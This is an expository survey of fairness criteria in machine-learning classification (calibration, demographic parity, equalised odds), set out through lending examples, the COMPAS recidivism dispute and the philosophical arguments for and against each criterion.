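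Achieving both calibration and one equal error rate requires a different kind of randomness. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, measure errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and his colleagues did. Suppose the bank's scores are calibrated, and good borrowers score 0.8 on average in group 0 but only 0.7 in group 1. If the bank cannot improve its predictions for group 1, it can equalise the averages only by making its predictions for group 0 worse. It picks half of group 0 at random, ignores their files, and gives each of them the group's base rate, 0.6, as a score. The scores remain calibrated, and the average for good borrowers in group 0 falls to 0.7.

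This widens the other gap, between the average scores of people who would default. Those averages were 0.30 in group 0 and 0.13 in group 1 before the change, and are 0.45 and 0.13 after it. The method can also fail. If good borrowers in group 1 scored below 0.6 on average, the bank could not match them even by ignoring every file in group 0. Pleiss and colleagues found this with COMPAS, where equalising the false positive measure would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate. In a test on heart disease, where the two age groups already had similar error costs, the method changed very little.

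Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors, but they find the solution hard to accept. It equalises the groups only by harming one of them, and chance decides which of its members bear the harm. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, collect three objections to random decisions of this kind:

- They waste information that the decision-maker already has.
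- They are unfair to individuals, because a person whose case is clear may lose out to someone whose case is doubtful.
- They can leave one group worse off and no group better off.

All three objections apply to the equalised-odds bank with the weaker classifier for group 1. It turns away a random 24% of the people it would have approved in group 0, and nobody in group 1 gets a better decision as a result. Using two thresholds on a score reduces the unfairness to individuals, since a random draw then decides only the cases between the thresholds. Agarwal and Deshpande also mention the practical problem that someone who applies twice may get two different answers.

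Pinzón and colleagues defend randomness by pointing out that it is sometimes the only fair way to allocate something scarce that people cannot share. This is a good argument for a lottery among people with equal claims, but it is less persuasive when a bank knows that one applicant is much more likely to repay than another.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about people who are hard to classify. They tried this when predicting poverty from a survey of 70,305 Mexican households. By using more facts about one group than about the other, they achieved equalised odds without randomising predictions. When they instead required calibration and equal opportunity, both groups had lower error rates than under randomisation with the same average number of facts per person. The approach works only if there are more facts to collect, so it cannot help a bank that already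 uses everything it can find out about group 1.

### When a constant is the best fair classifier

In the savings-account example from Pinzón and colleagues, no classifier with equal opportunity is more accurate than one that approves everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. If the bank refuses 100 people without savings accounts in group 0, it avoids 55 bad loans and turns away 45 good borrowers, a net gain of 10 correct decisions. Those 45 are 8.6% of the group's good borrowers, so equal opportunity requires the bank to turn away 8.6% of the good borrowers in group 1 as well. The bank loses the least accuracy there by refusing people without savings accounts, but this turns away about 66 good borrowers and avoids only 22 bad loans. The net loss of 44 correct decisions in group 1 outweighs the gain in group 0.

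Pinzón and colleagues prove that such data can exist for any set of features with at least two possible values. They also prove that the problem cannot occur if each group contains some people whose chance of repaying is above 50% and some whose chance is below 50%. The example does not meet this condition because everyone in group 1 has at least a 75% chance of repaying. Many real datasets probably do meet it, but the condition guarantees only that some classifier satisfying equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant classifier, perhaps by very little.

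A fairness score therefore means little without the classifier's accuracy and, for comparison, the accuracy of a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained image networks with a penalty for violating demographic parity. If the penalty was too strong, a network could end up giving nearly everyone the same answer. They discarded any network that kept less than a quarter of the unconstrained network's advantage over a constant classifier. The discarded networks could have looked like the best ones if judged on the parity gap alone.

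### Networks that infer group membership

Separate thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, and using it may be unlawful. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate classifier for a bank that has only the other features. The bank starts with its unconstrained classifier and reverses some of the decisions. To choose which, it estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group and calculates

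bias score = (effect of reversing the decision on the gap) / (confidence in the decision)

Suppose two approved applicants each have a 90% probability of belonging to group 0, so refusing either would narrow the parity gap by the same expected amount. One has a 55% chance of repaying and the other 95%, which gives confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale where a 50% chance is 0. The first applicant's bias score is nine times as high, so the bank refuses that person first.

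For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the bank reverses every decision whose bias score passes a single cutoff. Equalised odds requires two bias scores, one for each error rate, and the bank uses a weighted sum of them to choose which decisions to reverse. In a test with artificial data, Chen and colleagues found that tightening the permitted gap from 15 points to 1 point restored some decisions that the looser limit had reversed. The bank therefore cannot use a single number to rank decisions by how unfair they are under equalised odds.

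Ordinary training with a fairness penalty can produce a similar rule without anyone designing it. Lohaus and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces, using one attribute, such as smiling, as the label and another, such as gender, as the group. They used 72 such pairs, with 12 penalty strengths each, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the group from the values in each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to predict. When the label was whether a person looked attractive and the group was gender, the linear classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

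To test whether the networks used information about gender, Lohaus and colleagues approximated the networks' decisions with a weighted sum of an ordinary prediction and an estimate of the person's gender. They then replaced the gender estimate with a typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to about 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% when they retrained a network from a different random start. Where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, the swap changed few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same result from methods that remove group information from a network's internal values. Their approximation is also too rough to prove that any particular person got a worse decision because of gender.

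The result fits the theory that the most accurate classifier satisfying demographic parity treats the groups differently. It also means that an untrained network and a network trained for parity can have equally small parity gaps for opposite reasons. The untrained network's output may barely depend on anything related to group, while the trained network may detect the group and compensate for it.

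### Decisions that are calibrated

Yes-or-no decisions are calibrated when the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false omission rate (FOR) both match across groups. Benger and Ligett, who call this criterion sufficiency, give an algorithm that finds the most accurate classifier that meets it.

The algorithm starts with calibrated scores and works out which combinations of PPV and FOR are possible in each group. For a given selection rate, a threshold gives the best combination, with a coin toss for people who score exactly at the threshold. The bank can reach worse combinations by mixing this rule with a lottery that selects the same share of people. The algorithm then follows the edge of the area where the groups' possible combinations overlap and picks the point with the lowest expected loss. This point is usually the best that one group can achieve but worse than the other group's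 best, so the other group's decisions must be partly random.

On credit scores for white and Black borrowers, the most accurate unconstrained classifier was right 88.2% of the time. Its PPV was 91% for white borrowers and 79% for Black borrowers, and its FOR was 20% and 13% respectively. The algorithm brought the PPV to 91% and the FOR to 23% in both groups, so good borrowers made up a larger share of the people refused in each group. Accuracy fell to 86.8%. When the task was to predict the income of men and women from Californian census data, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The PPV and FOR did not match exactly between men and women, because the scores were only approximately calibrated, but the average gaps were below half a percentage point.

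Calibrated decisions move the bank away from demographic parity. Benger and Ligett's equation for the selection rate can be rearranged to give the parity gap:

s₀ − s₁ = (p₀ − p₁) / (PPV − FOR)

Since PPV − FOR is at most 1, the parity gap is at least as large as the difference in base rates, whereas under equalised odds it is at most that large. To achieve a PPV of 90% and an FOR of 10% in both groups, the bank must approve 62.5% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, a gap of 37.5 points. It is then wrong about 10% of each group, as it was with the original equalised-odds classifier, but the TPR is 94% in group 0 and 75% in group 1, and the FPR is 16% in group 0 and 4% in group 1.

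Benger and Ligett measure the distance from equalised odds by comparing each group's TPR and FPR with the rates for the whole population and averaging the differences over everyone. For this bank, the distance is about 7 points. Their algorithm can also search for the calibrated classifier with the smallest distance, and they report that it is often about as accurate as the most accurate calibrated one. But even this classifier may be far from equalised odds.

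## Arguments over demographic parity

Demographic parity usually costs a lender more than equalised odds does, so its supporters need to explain why equal selection rates are worth having. When Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds in 2016, they objected that a bank can satisfy demographic parity while assessing one group's applicants carelessly, and that parity rules out perfect predictions when base rates differ. The first objection shows only that parity is not sufficient. The strength of the second depends on why the base rates differ and whether the decision benefits the people who receive it.

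### Careful selection in one group and guesswork in the other

Suppose the bank uses its classifier for group 0 but approves a random 58% of group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 540 | 174 |
| Refused, would repay | 60 | 126 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 406 |
| Refused, would default | 360 | 294 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 58% |
| TPR | 90% | 58% |
| FPR | 10% | 58% |
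| Overall error | 10% | 53% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but a good borrower has a 90% chance of a loan in group 0 and a 58% chance in group 1. The bank may not intend this difference. Hardt and colleagues point out that it can happen when a lender has too little data about one group to tell that group's good borrowers from its bad ones.

Dwork and colleagues had already described cases of bad faith. In a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, then cites their failures as a reason to exclude the group in future. They add that a firm can create the same bad record by accident if it picks from the group at random. In the table, 70% of the borrowers in group 1 default, compared with 21% under the bank's original classifier. Dwork and colleagues also report a milder version in hiring, where firms that knew auditors would count their interviews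 with minority candidates invited enough of them but took less care to invite the strongest.

In another of their examples, a well-meaning employer recruits only from finance. The most talented students in one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group it is the reverse. The employer can hire equal shares of both groups and still get the most talented students from one and the less talented from the other. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding it from the employer would not help.

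A recent test on real loans shows how little one can learn from a good parity figure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports results for Lending Club, an American online lender, with borrowers grouped by income. Before any adjustment, the model predicted default much more often for low-income borrowers, with a ratio of 2.78 between the groups' rates. After an adjustment for demographic parity, the ratio was 0.97, which looks like near-perfect fairness. The adjusted model reached this ratio by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter.

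### Parity alone and parity with other requirements

None of these examples shows that parity causes careless selection. By lowering its threshold for group 1, the bank can approve 580 people there, of whom 297 would repay, compared with 174 if it guesses. A lender that wants its money back has good reason to use the threshold instead of guessing if it can tell which applicants are more likely to repay. If it cannot, parity does not require it to find out more about them.

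Equal opportunity, one of the criteria that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, has a similar weakness. If the bank approves a random 90% of group 1, its true positive rate is 90% in both groups. But it lends to 90% of the people in group 1 who would default, compared with 10% in group 0. Equalised odds rules out both kinds of guesswork, because it would also require a 10% false positive rate in group 1. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer equalised odds, but not equal opportunity, to parity.

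In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) reviewed the arguments of Dwork, Hardt and their colleagues and found the case against demographic parity "rather weak". Dwork and colleagues objected only to using parity as a complete definition of fairness. They preferred individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly, and worked out a way to combine it with parity when two groups differ, which they call "fair affirmative action".

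Their method first matches the members of one group to members of the other, keeping each match as close as possible and giving similar people similar matches. It then chooses the best decisions for the second group and treats each member of the first group the same way as their matches. If applicants differ only in credit score, the method roughly matches them by rank, so when the bank approves the top 58% of group 0, it also approves the top 58% of group 1. This satisfies parity without letting the bank deliberately choose the wrong people.

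A classifier can also satisfy demographic parity for whole groups while treating some of their members unfairly. Suppose a bank's applicants are Black men, Black women, white men and white women in equal numbers, and it approves every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies parity for both race and sex, yet it refuses every Black woman. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as "fairness gerrymandering", a term from earlier work by Michael Kearns and others. Kearns's remedy is to check a large collection of subgroups, giving less weight to small ones because their rates are hard to measure.

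Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, found signs of the same problem in data on more than 100,000 small loans in Spain. Lending could look fair when they compared applicants by one characteristic, but differences between groups could grow when they combined several, such as gender, age, marital status and number of children.

Gerrymandering is a problem for error-rate parity as well as demographic parity. A bank could equalise false positive rates by race and by sex and still have very unequal rates for Black women, which is why Kearns's remedy covers false positive rates too. Individual fairness has a version of the same problem. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) examines a strict form of individual fairness, in which people with the same true chance of a positive label must get the same prediction. If every applicant has a slightly different chance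 of repaying, the rule places no limit on the bank, because no two applicants have to get the same prediction.

Some critics object that equal outcomes are the wrong thing to measure. Mougan, State and colleagues, in a paper included in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), argue that researchers have used demographic parity to represent equal treatment, although one can hold without the other. For example, a bank might approve half of each group by accepting renters in one and homeowners in the other, which produces equal outcomes through unequal treatment. This is a good reason not to call parity "equal treatment", but many of its supporters want equal outcomes for their own sake.

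### Ruling out perfect predictions

A bank with perfect foresight would fail demographic parity, because group 0's base rate is double group 1's. Hardt and colleagues think perfect predictions can hardly be discriminatory, since they match what borrowers do.

The objection is strongest where nobody minds that the groups differ. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) supposes that gender affects how much people seek thrills, which affects whether they go bungee jumping. A model that predicts interest in bungee jumping from thrill-seeking will select one gender more often and so fail demographic parity, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. In medicine, Grazioso and colleagues note that doctors have no reason to want a test to diagnose an illness equally often in men and women if one sex gets it more. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) questions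 whether the criterion is consistent, since it is unclear why we should accept that the labels differ between groups but reject predictions that match them.

One reply is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same qualifications. The bungee-jumping model satisfies this, because men and women who seek thrills equally get the same prediction. However, Grazioso and colleagues warn that the condition can hide a disparity if the chosen factor is a proxy for group membership. In the river example, the classifier that approves only northerners treats both groups identically on each side of the river, so it has perfect conditional parity given address despite an overall gap of 60 points.

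Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape* that conditional demographic parity becomes equalised odds when the factor it conditions on is the label itself. A difference in recorded outcomes can therefore justify unequal approval rates under equalised odds, whereas nothing can justify them under demographic parity.

Räz makes this difference central to his defence of parity. He calls equalised odds and calibration "conservative", because a classifier that reproduces the recorded outcomes perfectly always satisfies both. Demographic parity can require decisions that change the status quo. If group 1 repays half as often as group 0, lending based on perfect predictions will approve its members half as often and still satisfy both equalised odds and calibration.

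In *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, Hertweck and Räz (2021) call the statistical dependence between group and label the "legacy" term, because it already exists in the world and no change to the classifier can alter it. A perfect predictor's decisions match the labels, so they have the same dependence on group.

Parity's ability to change the status quo is useful only where the status quo should change. Parity would also require a travel company to advertise bungee jumping equally to men and women, regardless of their interests. Räz's argument counters the claim that parity is never appropriate, but it does not establish which differences between groups a classifier should not reproduce.

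### What a perfect predictor predicts

Even a model that predicts its label perfectly can serve a decision-maker badly if the label is a poor measure of what they care about. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that the label is always a stand-in. A hiring model might predict how closely a candidate resembles current employees, when the employer wants to know who will do the job well. If the current staff are mostly men for reasons unrelated to ability, a change that makes the model less accurate at predicting resemblance could make it more accurate at predicting ability. Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

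This is the best recent reply to the claim that parity wastes accuracy, but it does not show that parity is the right correction. Suppose that 30% of group 1 repays according to the records, but 45% would have repaid if lenders had treated them as they treated group 0. A perfect predictor of the corrected outcome would still have a parity gap of 15 points. Parity matches the corrected outcome only if the correction removes the whole difference in repayment rates between the groups.

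Equalised odds and equal opportunity can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone also argues that they cannot, because both are defined in terms of it. They require certain kinds of accuracy to be equal across groups, and a lender can achieve this by predicting less accurately for one group, as the lender had to in the credit data of Hardt and colleagues.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections to parity, that it ignores merit and that it is inefficient. On efficiency, it cites a review of affirmative action by the economists Harry Holzer and David Neumark, who found the evidence against such policies "weak at best". This gives parity some support, although affirmative action rarely demands exactly equal selection rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes a similar case for courts, applying both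 demographic parity and equalised odds. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data, and in the lending example it is large.

### When unequal base rates are unjust

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when demographic parity is morally required. They start from a framework by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues that contrasts two views of the data. On one view, the data show people's abilities roughly as they are. On the other, the groups have equal abilities, and any difference in the data comes from faulty measurement. The second view supports demographic parity, because equal selection rates would then correct the measurement error.

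Hertweck and colleagues think this leaves out much of what people find unfair. They trace a person through four stages: potential at birth, the abilities the person develops, the measurements a decision-maker sees, and the decision. "Measurement bias" makes groups with equal abilities look different. "Life's bias" gives groups with equal potential different abilities, for example because one group goes to worse schools.

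They illustrate the difference with a loan example from Reuben Binns, who also studies fairness in machine learning. Suppose records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, so the records are misleading and the women were just as reliable. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are correct, but the difference may still be unjust. Castelnovo and colleagues similarly argue that data on income and occupation can describe the whole population accurately and still contain the effects of long-standing discrimination.

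Only some of the differences that develop during life are unjust, and theories of justice disagree about which. Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust if the people affected are not responsible for it. John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from natural talent, provided social class does not influence them and institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores there.

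Hertweck and colleagues note that luck egalitarians and Rawlsians would still agree about many real inequalities, including many in the United States. But a bank cannot tell from its own data whether the cause of a difference in base rates is just, because rates of 60% and 30% look the same either way.

This suggests that a classifier should satisfy demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or injustice has made them look different. Hertweck and colleagues think this is the most natural moral argument for parity, but they give one counterexample to the "if" and another to the "only if".

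The counterexample to the "if" half involves a severe illness that begins before birth. All groups naturally have the same risk, but pollution raises it, and discrimination has forced one group to live near chemical factories, so the difference in base rates is plainly unjust. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the illness but causes regular migraines, and a test can predict perfectly which babies will need it. Suppose 3% of babies in the group near the factories will need the treatment and 1% in the other group. To treat both groups at the same rate, doctors would have to leave sick babies untreated, treat healthy ones and give them migraines, or both.

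Here the perfect predictor seems entirely fair. Everyone who needs the treatment gets it, everyone else avoids the side effects, and nobody would be better off under any other policy. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this argument differs from the usual one, that parity lowers total welfare, because no one has to lose for others to benefit.

The medical example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't transfer easily to loans or jobs, because someone who would default may still want the loan, while a healthy patient is glad to go without treatment. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many favorable decisions can also harm the person who receives them, as when a student suffers at a university that is too demanding. That is true, but a rejected applicant can still reasonably complain that injustice made them a worse risk, and no one in the medical example has such a complaint about the decision.

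The counterexample to the "only if" half concerns drones that rescue people from floods. One group mostly lives in a crowded city and the other in sparse suburbs, by preference and without any injustice. A drone sent to the city is more likely to save someone, so a model that maximises rescues might make a city resident ten times as likely to be saved as a suburban one. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the groups should have more equal chances. They admit this example is less decisive and recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

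The flood example may be a better argument for choosing a different label than for demographic parity. The model predicts whether a rescue will succeed. If the label instead recorded whether a person needs rescuing, it would be positive for everyone, and equal opportunity would require the same thing as demographic parity. Someone who rejects parity in general could therefore still accept equal chances of rescue.

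### Whether equal selection rates help

Both counterexamples depend on how the decision affects the people concerned, and Hertweck and colleagues suggest that future work should judge fairness criteria partly by this effect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers demographic parity especially relevant where a positive decision is desirable and reliable labels are hard to obtain. It gives credit as one example, though a loan is desirable mainly for someone who can repay it.

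If the bank lowers its threshold until it approves 58% of group 1, most of the extra loans go to people who will default. If defaulting ruins borrowers' credit records or makes them lose their homes, the policy may leave group 1 worse off overall. Lowering the threshold for job interviews in the same way would do little harm, since an unsuccessful candidate loses only some time.

The most accurate way to reach parity is for the bank to approve 44% of each group. It then lends to about 18 more good borrowers in group 1, but it also makes about 84 more bad loans in that group and turns away about 108 more good borrowers in group 0. Whether this tradeoff is fair depends on how the difference in base rates arose and on whether lending is the right place to correct it.

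*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes a more hopeful view. It proposes transforming real data before training so that they resemble a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which neither the features nor the labels depend on group. Base rates are equal in that world, so a classifier trained on data from it satisfies demographic parity, and the fairness criteria no longer conflict.

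The approach makes the moral assumption explicit, which is an advantage over adjusting a threshold, but the bank still faces a financial conflict. If 60% of group 1 repays in the desired world but only 30% does in the actual world, a classifier that is accurate for the desired world will approve many people who actually default. The bank, the borrowers or a government that guarantees the loans has to bear the cost of those defaults.

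Partial parity may avoid some of these drawbacks. Hertweck and Räz trained classifiers on three standard datasets with a penalty for violating one fairness criterion, then measured the others. Penalising violations of demographic parity also brought the classifiers closer to equalised odds, and vice versa.

In the lending example, the most accurate unconstrained classifier has higher true and false positive rates in group 0. Moving the thresholds part of the way towards demographic parity makes these rates equal between the groups. If the bank continues to full parity, the rates become higher in group 1.

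Dwork and colleagues give another reason to want some parity, even from a lender that treats similar people similarly. In their example, a protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and nine-tenths of its members have poor credit, compared with one-tenth of everyone else. A lender shows one advertisement to people with good credit and a less attractive one to people with poor credit. A hostile lender could replace the second advertisement with an insulting message and drive away most of the protected group but only a small share of its other customers, while still treating people with similar credit alike. A limit on the parity gap would prevent this, because the lender could not show the message to 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

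## Arguments over error-rate parity

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, so the criterion avoids one of the main objections to demographic parity. But real predictors make mistakes, and a court or lender that applies the same risk threshold to everyone will usually have different error rates in different groups. Unequal error rates are a good reason to investigate a classifier, but error rates alone do not prove that it is fair or unfair. Equal rates are especially weak evidence of fairness when the recorded labels are wrong or missing.

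### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about error rates concerns COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The tool's overall error rate was roughly the same for Black and white defendants, but the kinds of errors it made differed greatly between the two groups.

A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, to their criminal records. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica counted any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets.

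| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |
| Overall error | 36% | 33% |

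Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS rated Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were, it rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Northpointe compared people with the same prediction instead of people with the same outcome. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk had a new arrest, so the rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Anthony Flores and colleagues similarly reported that about the same percentage of Black and white defendants reoffended at each individual score.

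ProPublica's fairness criterion was equal false positive and false negative rates, Northpointe's was predictive parity, and Flores's was calibration. In a published reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that the company's measure reflects the needs of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that the results look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new arrest. Because these base rates differ, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides, as the proofs described earlier show. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points. Under equalised odds, that gap could not have exceeded the 12-point difference in base rates, so the difference in base rates does not by itself account for it.

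*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a cutoff date incorrectly, which raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the predictive values. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

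### The case for equal error rates

The basic argument for equalised odds is that people who behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. If two defendants would both stay out of trouble, it seems wrong for one to have a 45% chance of a higher-risk rating and the other a 23% chance because of race.

In an article accepted for publication in 2023, Loi and several co-authors state the more general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. If the justifying feature is whether a person would actually repay or reoffend, the principle seems to lead to equalised odds. If it is the risk a decision-maker can estimate from the available evidence, the principle points towards treating people with the same score alike, which is closer to Northpointe's view.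 Much of the COMPAS dispute is about which of these two features justifies unequal outcomes.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides were measuring different kinds of things. Predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, but deciding what to do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues for damages, because convicting an innocent person is worse than making one pay damages by mistake.

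Hellman, a law professor, recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because it reflects how a system weighs the two mistakes. Airport security searches many innocent travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though wrongly detaining a Black defendant mattered less than wrongly detaining a white one.

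She warns that this appearance can mislead, because error rates depend on who is in the pool. Suppose the Broward police had arrested about 1,640 more Black residents without good reason, and all of them were scored as low risk and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants, even though COMPAS treated none of the original defendants differently and the police treated many more Black people unjustly.

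For this reason, Hellman regards unequal error ratios as evidence of unfairness rather than unfairness itself. They give a court two reasons to look further:

- The labels may be biased, for instance because police arrest reoffenders from one group more often. The larger the effect on people's lives, the more it is worth spending to check the data.
- Accurate predictions may compound an earlier injustice. If children who suffered abuse are more likely to reoffend as adults, a parole board that uses this fact makes them pay for a wrong that someone else did to them.

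These are good reasons to investigate, but the error ratio adds less to them than Hellman suggests. A difference in base rates, which an auditor can see without calculating error rates, raises the same two questions. The ratio also doesn't measure how many mistakes a classifier makes. If a tool's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in one group and both 40% in the other, the ratio is 1 in each group.

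### One standard of risk, unequal error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that a decision-maker should instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then apply the same threshold to everyone. In pretrial detention, the threshold is the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50%.

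Such a rule generally produces unequal error rates, even if every risk estimate is correct. Suppose each of the bank's applicants has either a 90% or a 15% chance of repaying, and the bank approves everyone whose chance is above 50%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance | 600 | 200 |
| Applicants with a 15% chance | 400 | 800 |
| Approved, would repay | 540 | 180 |
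| Approved, would default | 60 | 20 |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 15% | 3% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| False omission rate | 15% | 15% |

Two applicants with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision. Good borrowers in group 1 still do worse on average, because more of them have a 15% chance of repaying, and the bank cannot tell them apart from the people who will default.

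Comparing error rates across groups runs into the problem of infra-marginality. The threshold determines how the bank treats marginal applicants, whose chances of repaying are close to it, but error rates also depend on how many applicants are far above or below it. Two groups' error rates can therefore differ under the same threshold or match under different ones.

To raise group 1's TPR to 90% without new information, the bank would have to approve 600 of the 800 people with a 15% chance of repaying, and 510 of those would default. It could instead lower group 0's TPR to 60% by refusing 200 people with a 90% chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that policies like these involve deliberately misjudging some people's risk and can harm members of every group.

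*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening as an example. It estimates people's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using data from a United States health survey, and assumes that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. With this threshold for everyone, screening misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. To make both rates 0.7%, doctors would have to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. They would then screen a white patient with a 1.2% risk, for whom the test is not worthwhile, and would not screen an Asian patient with a 2% risk, for whom it is.

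The example is persuasive because the threshold marks the point where screening is good for the patient. Detention is different because it harms the defendant, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that victims often know the offender, so much of the benefit goes to the defendant's own community. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging a tool by whether it does a racial minority more good than harm overall. Hellman rejects this comparison. She asks whether the tool treats the Black people it scores fairly compared with the white people it scores, and argues that benefits to other Black people don't settle that.

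### Careless estimates and missing information

The fairness of a shared threshold depends on the risk estimates it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could discriminate by judging applicants only on their neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. The resulting scores can be perfectly calibrated. In the example above, a bank that ignored every file in group 1 would give all 1,000 people a score equal to the group's base rate of 30% and refuse them all. Its scores would still be calibrated and its threshold the same for everyone, but the TPR would be 90% in group 0 and zero in group 1.

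Error rates reveal this kind of abuse when calibration does not. But the honest bank also had a large TPR gap, so an auditor would need to check whether the lender had used the information it had.

Using the same score threshold for everyone can also conceal different standards of risk, because a score that is calibrated by race may not be calibrated by sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would detain some women while releasing men who were just as likely to reoffend.

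Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains why groups with worse average outcomes tend to have lower true and false positive rates, even when a lender does not use group membership. Her model gives each applicant a true ability to repay, which the lender can only estimate. For people with the same true ability, the average score in a group is

(1 − γ) × group's average ability + γ × true ability

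where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the lender's data capture. Suppose the groups' average abilities are 60 and 40, and two applicants both have an ability of 60. If γ is 0.5, their expected scores are 60 and 50. If γ is 0.9, they are 60 and 58. The less the lender knows, the more each person's score reflects the average of similar people, and the more a strong applicant from the weaker group loses.

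Reich found the same pattern in United States census survey data. She used only people's assets, debt and income to predict whether they would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. People with no more than a high school education were less likely to be rated creditworthy than people with more education, both among those who later paid and among those who did not.

She proves that an imperfect lender can give the group with the lower base rate an equal or higher TPR only if that group's share of approvals exceeds its share of good borrowers, or if the predictions for that group are more accurate. The original bank with equalised odds meets the first condition, since group 1 makes up 33% of good borrowers but 37% of approvals.

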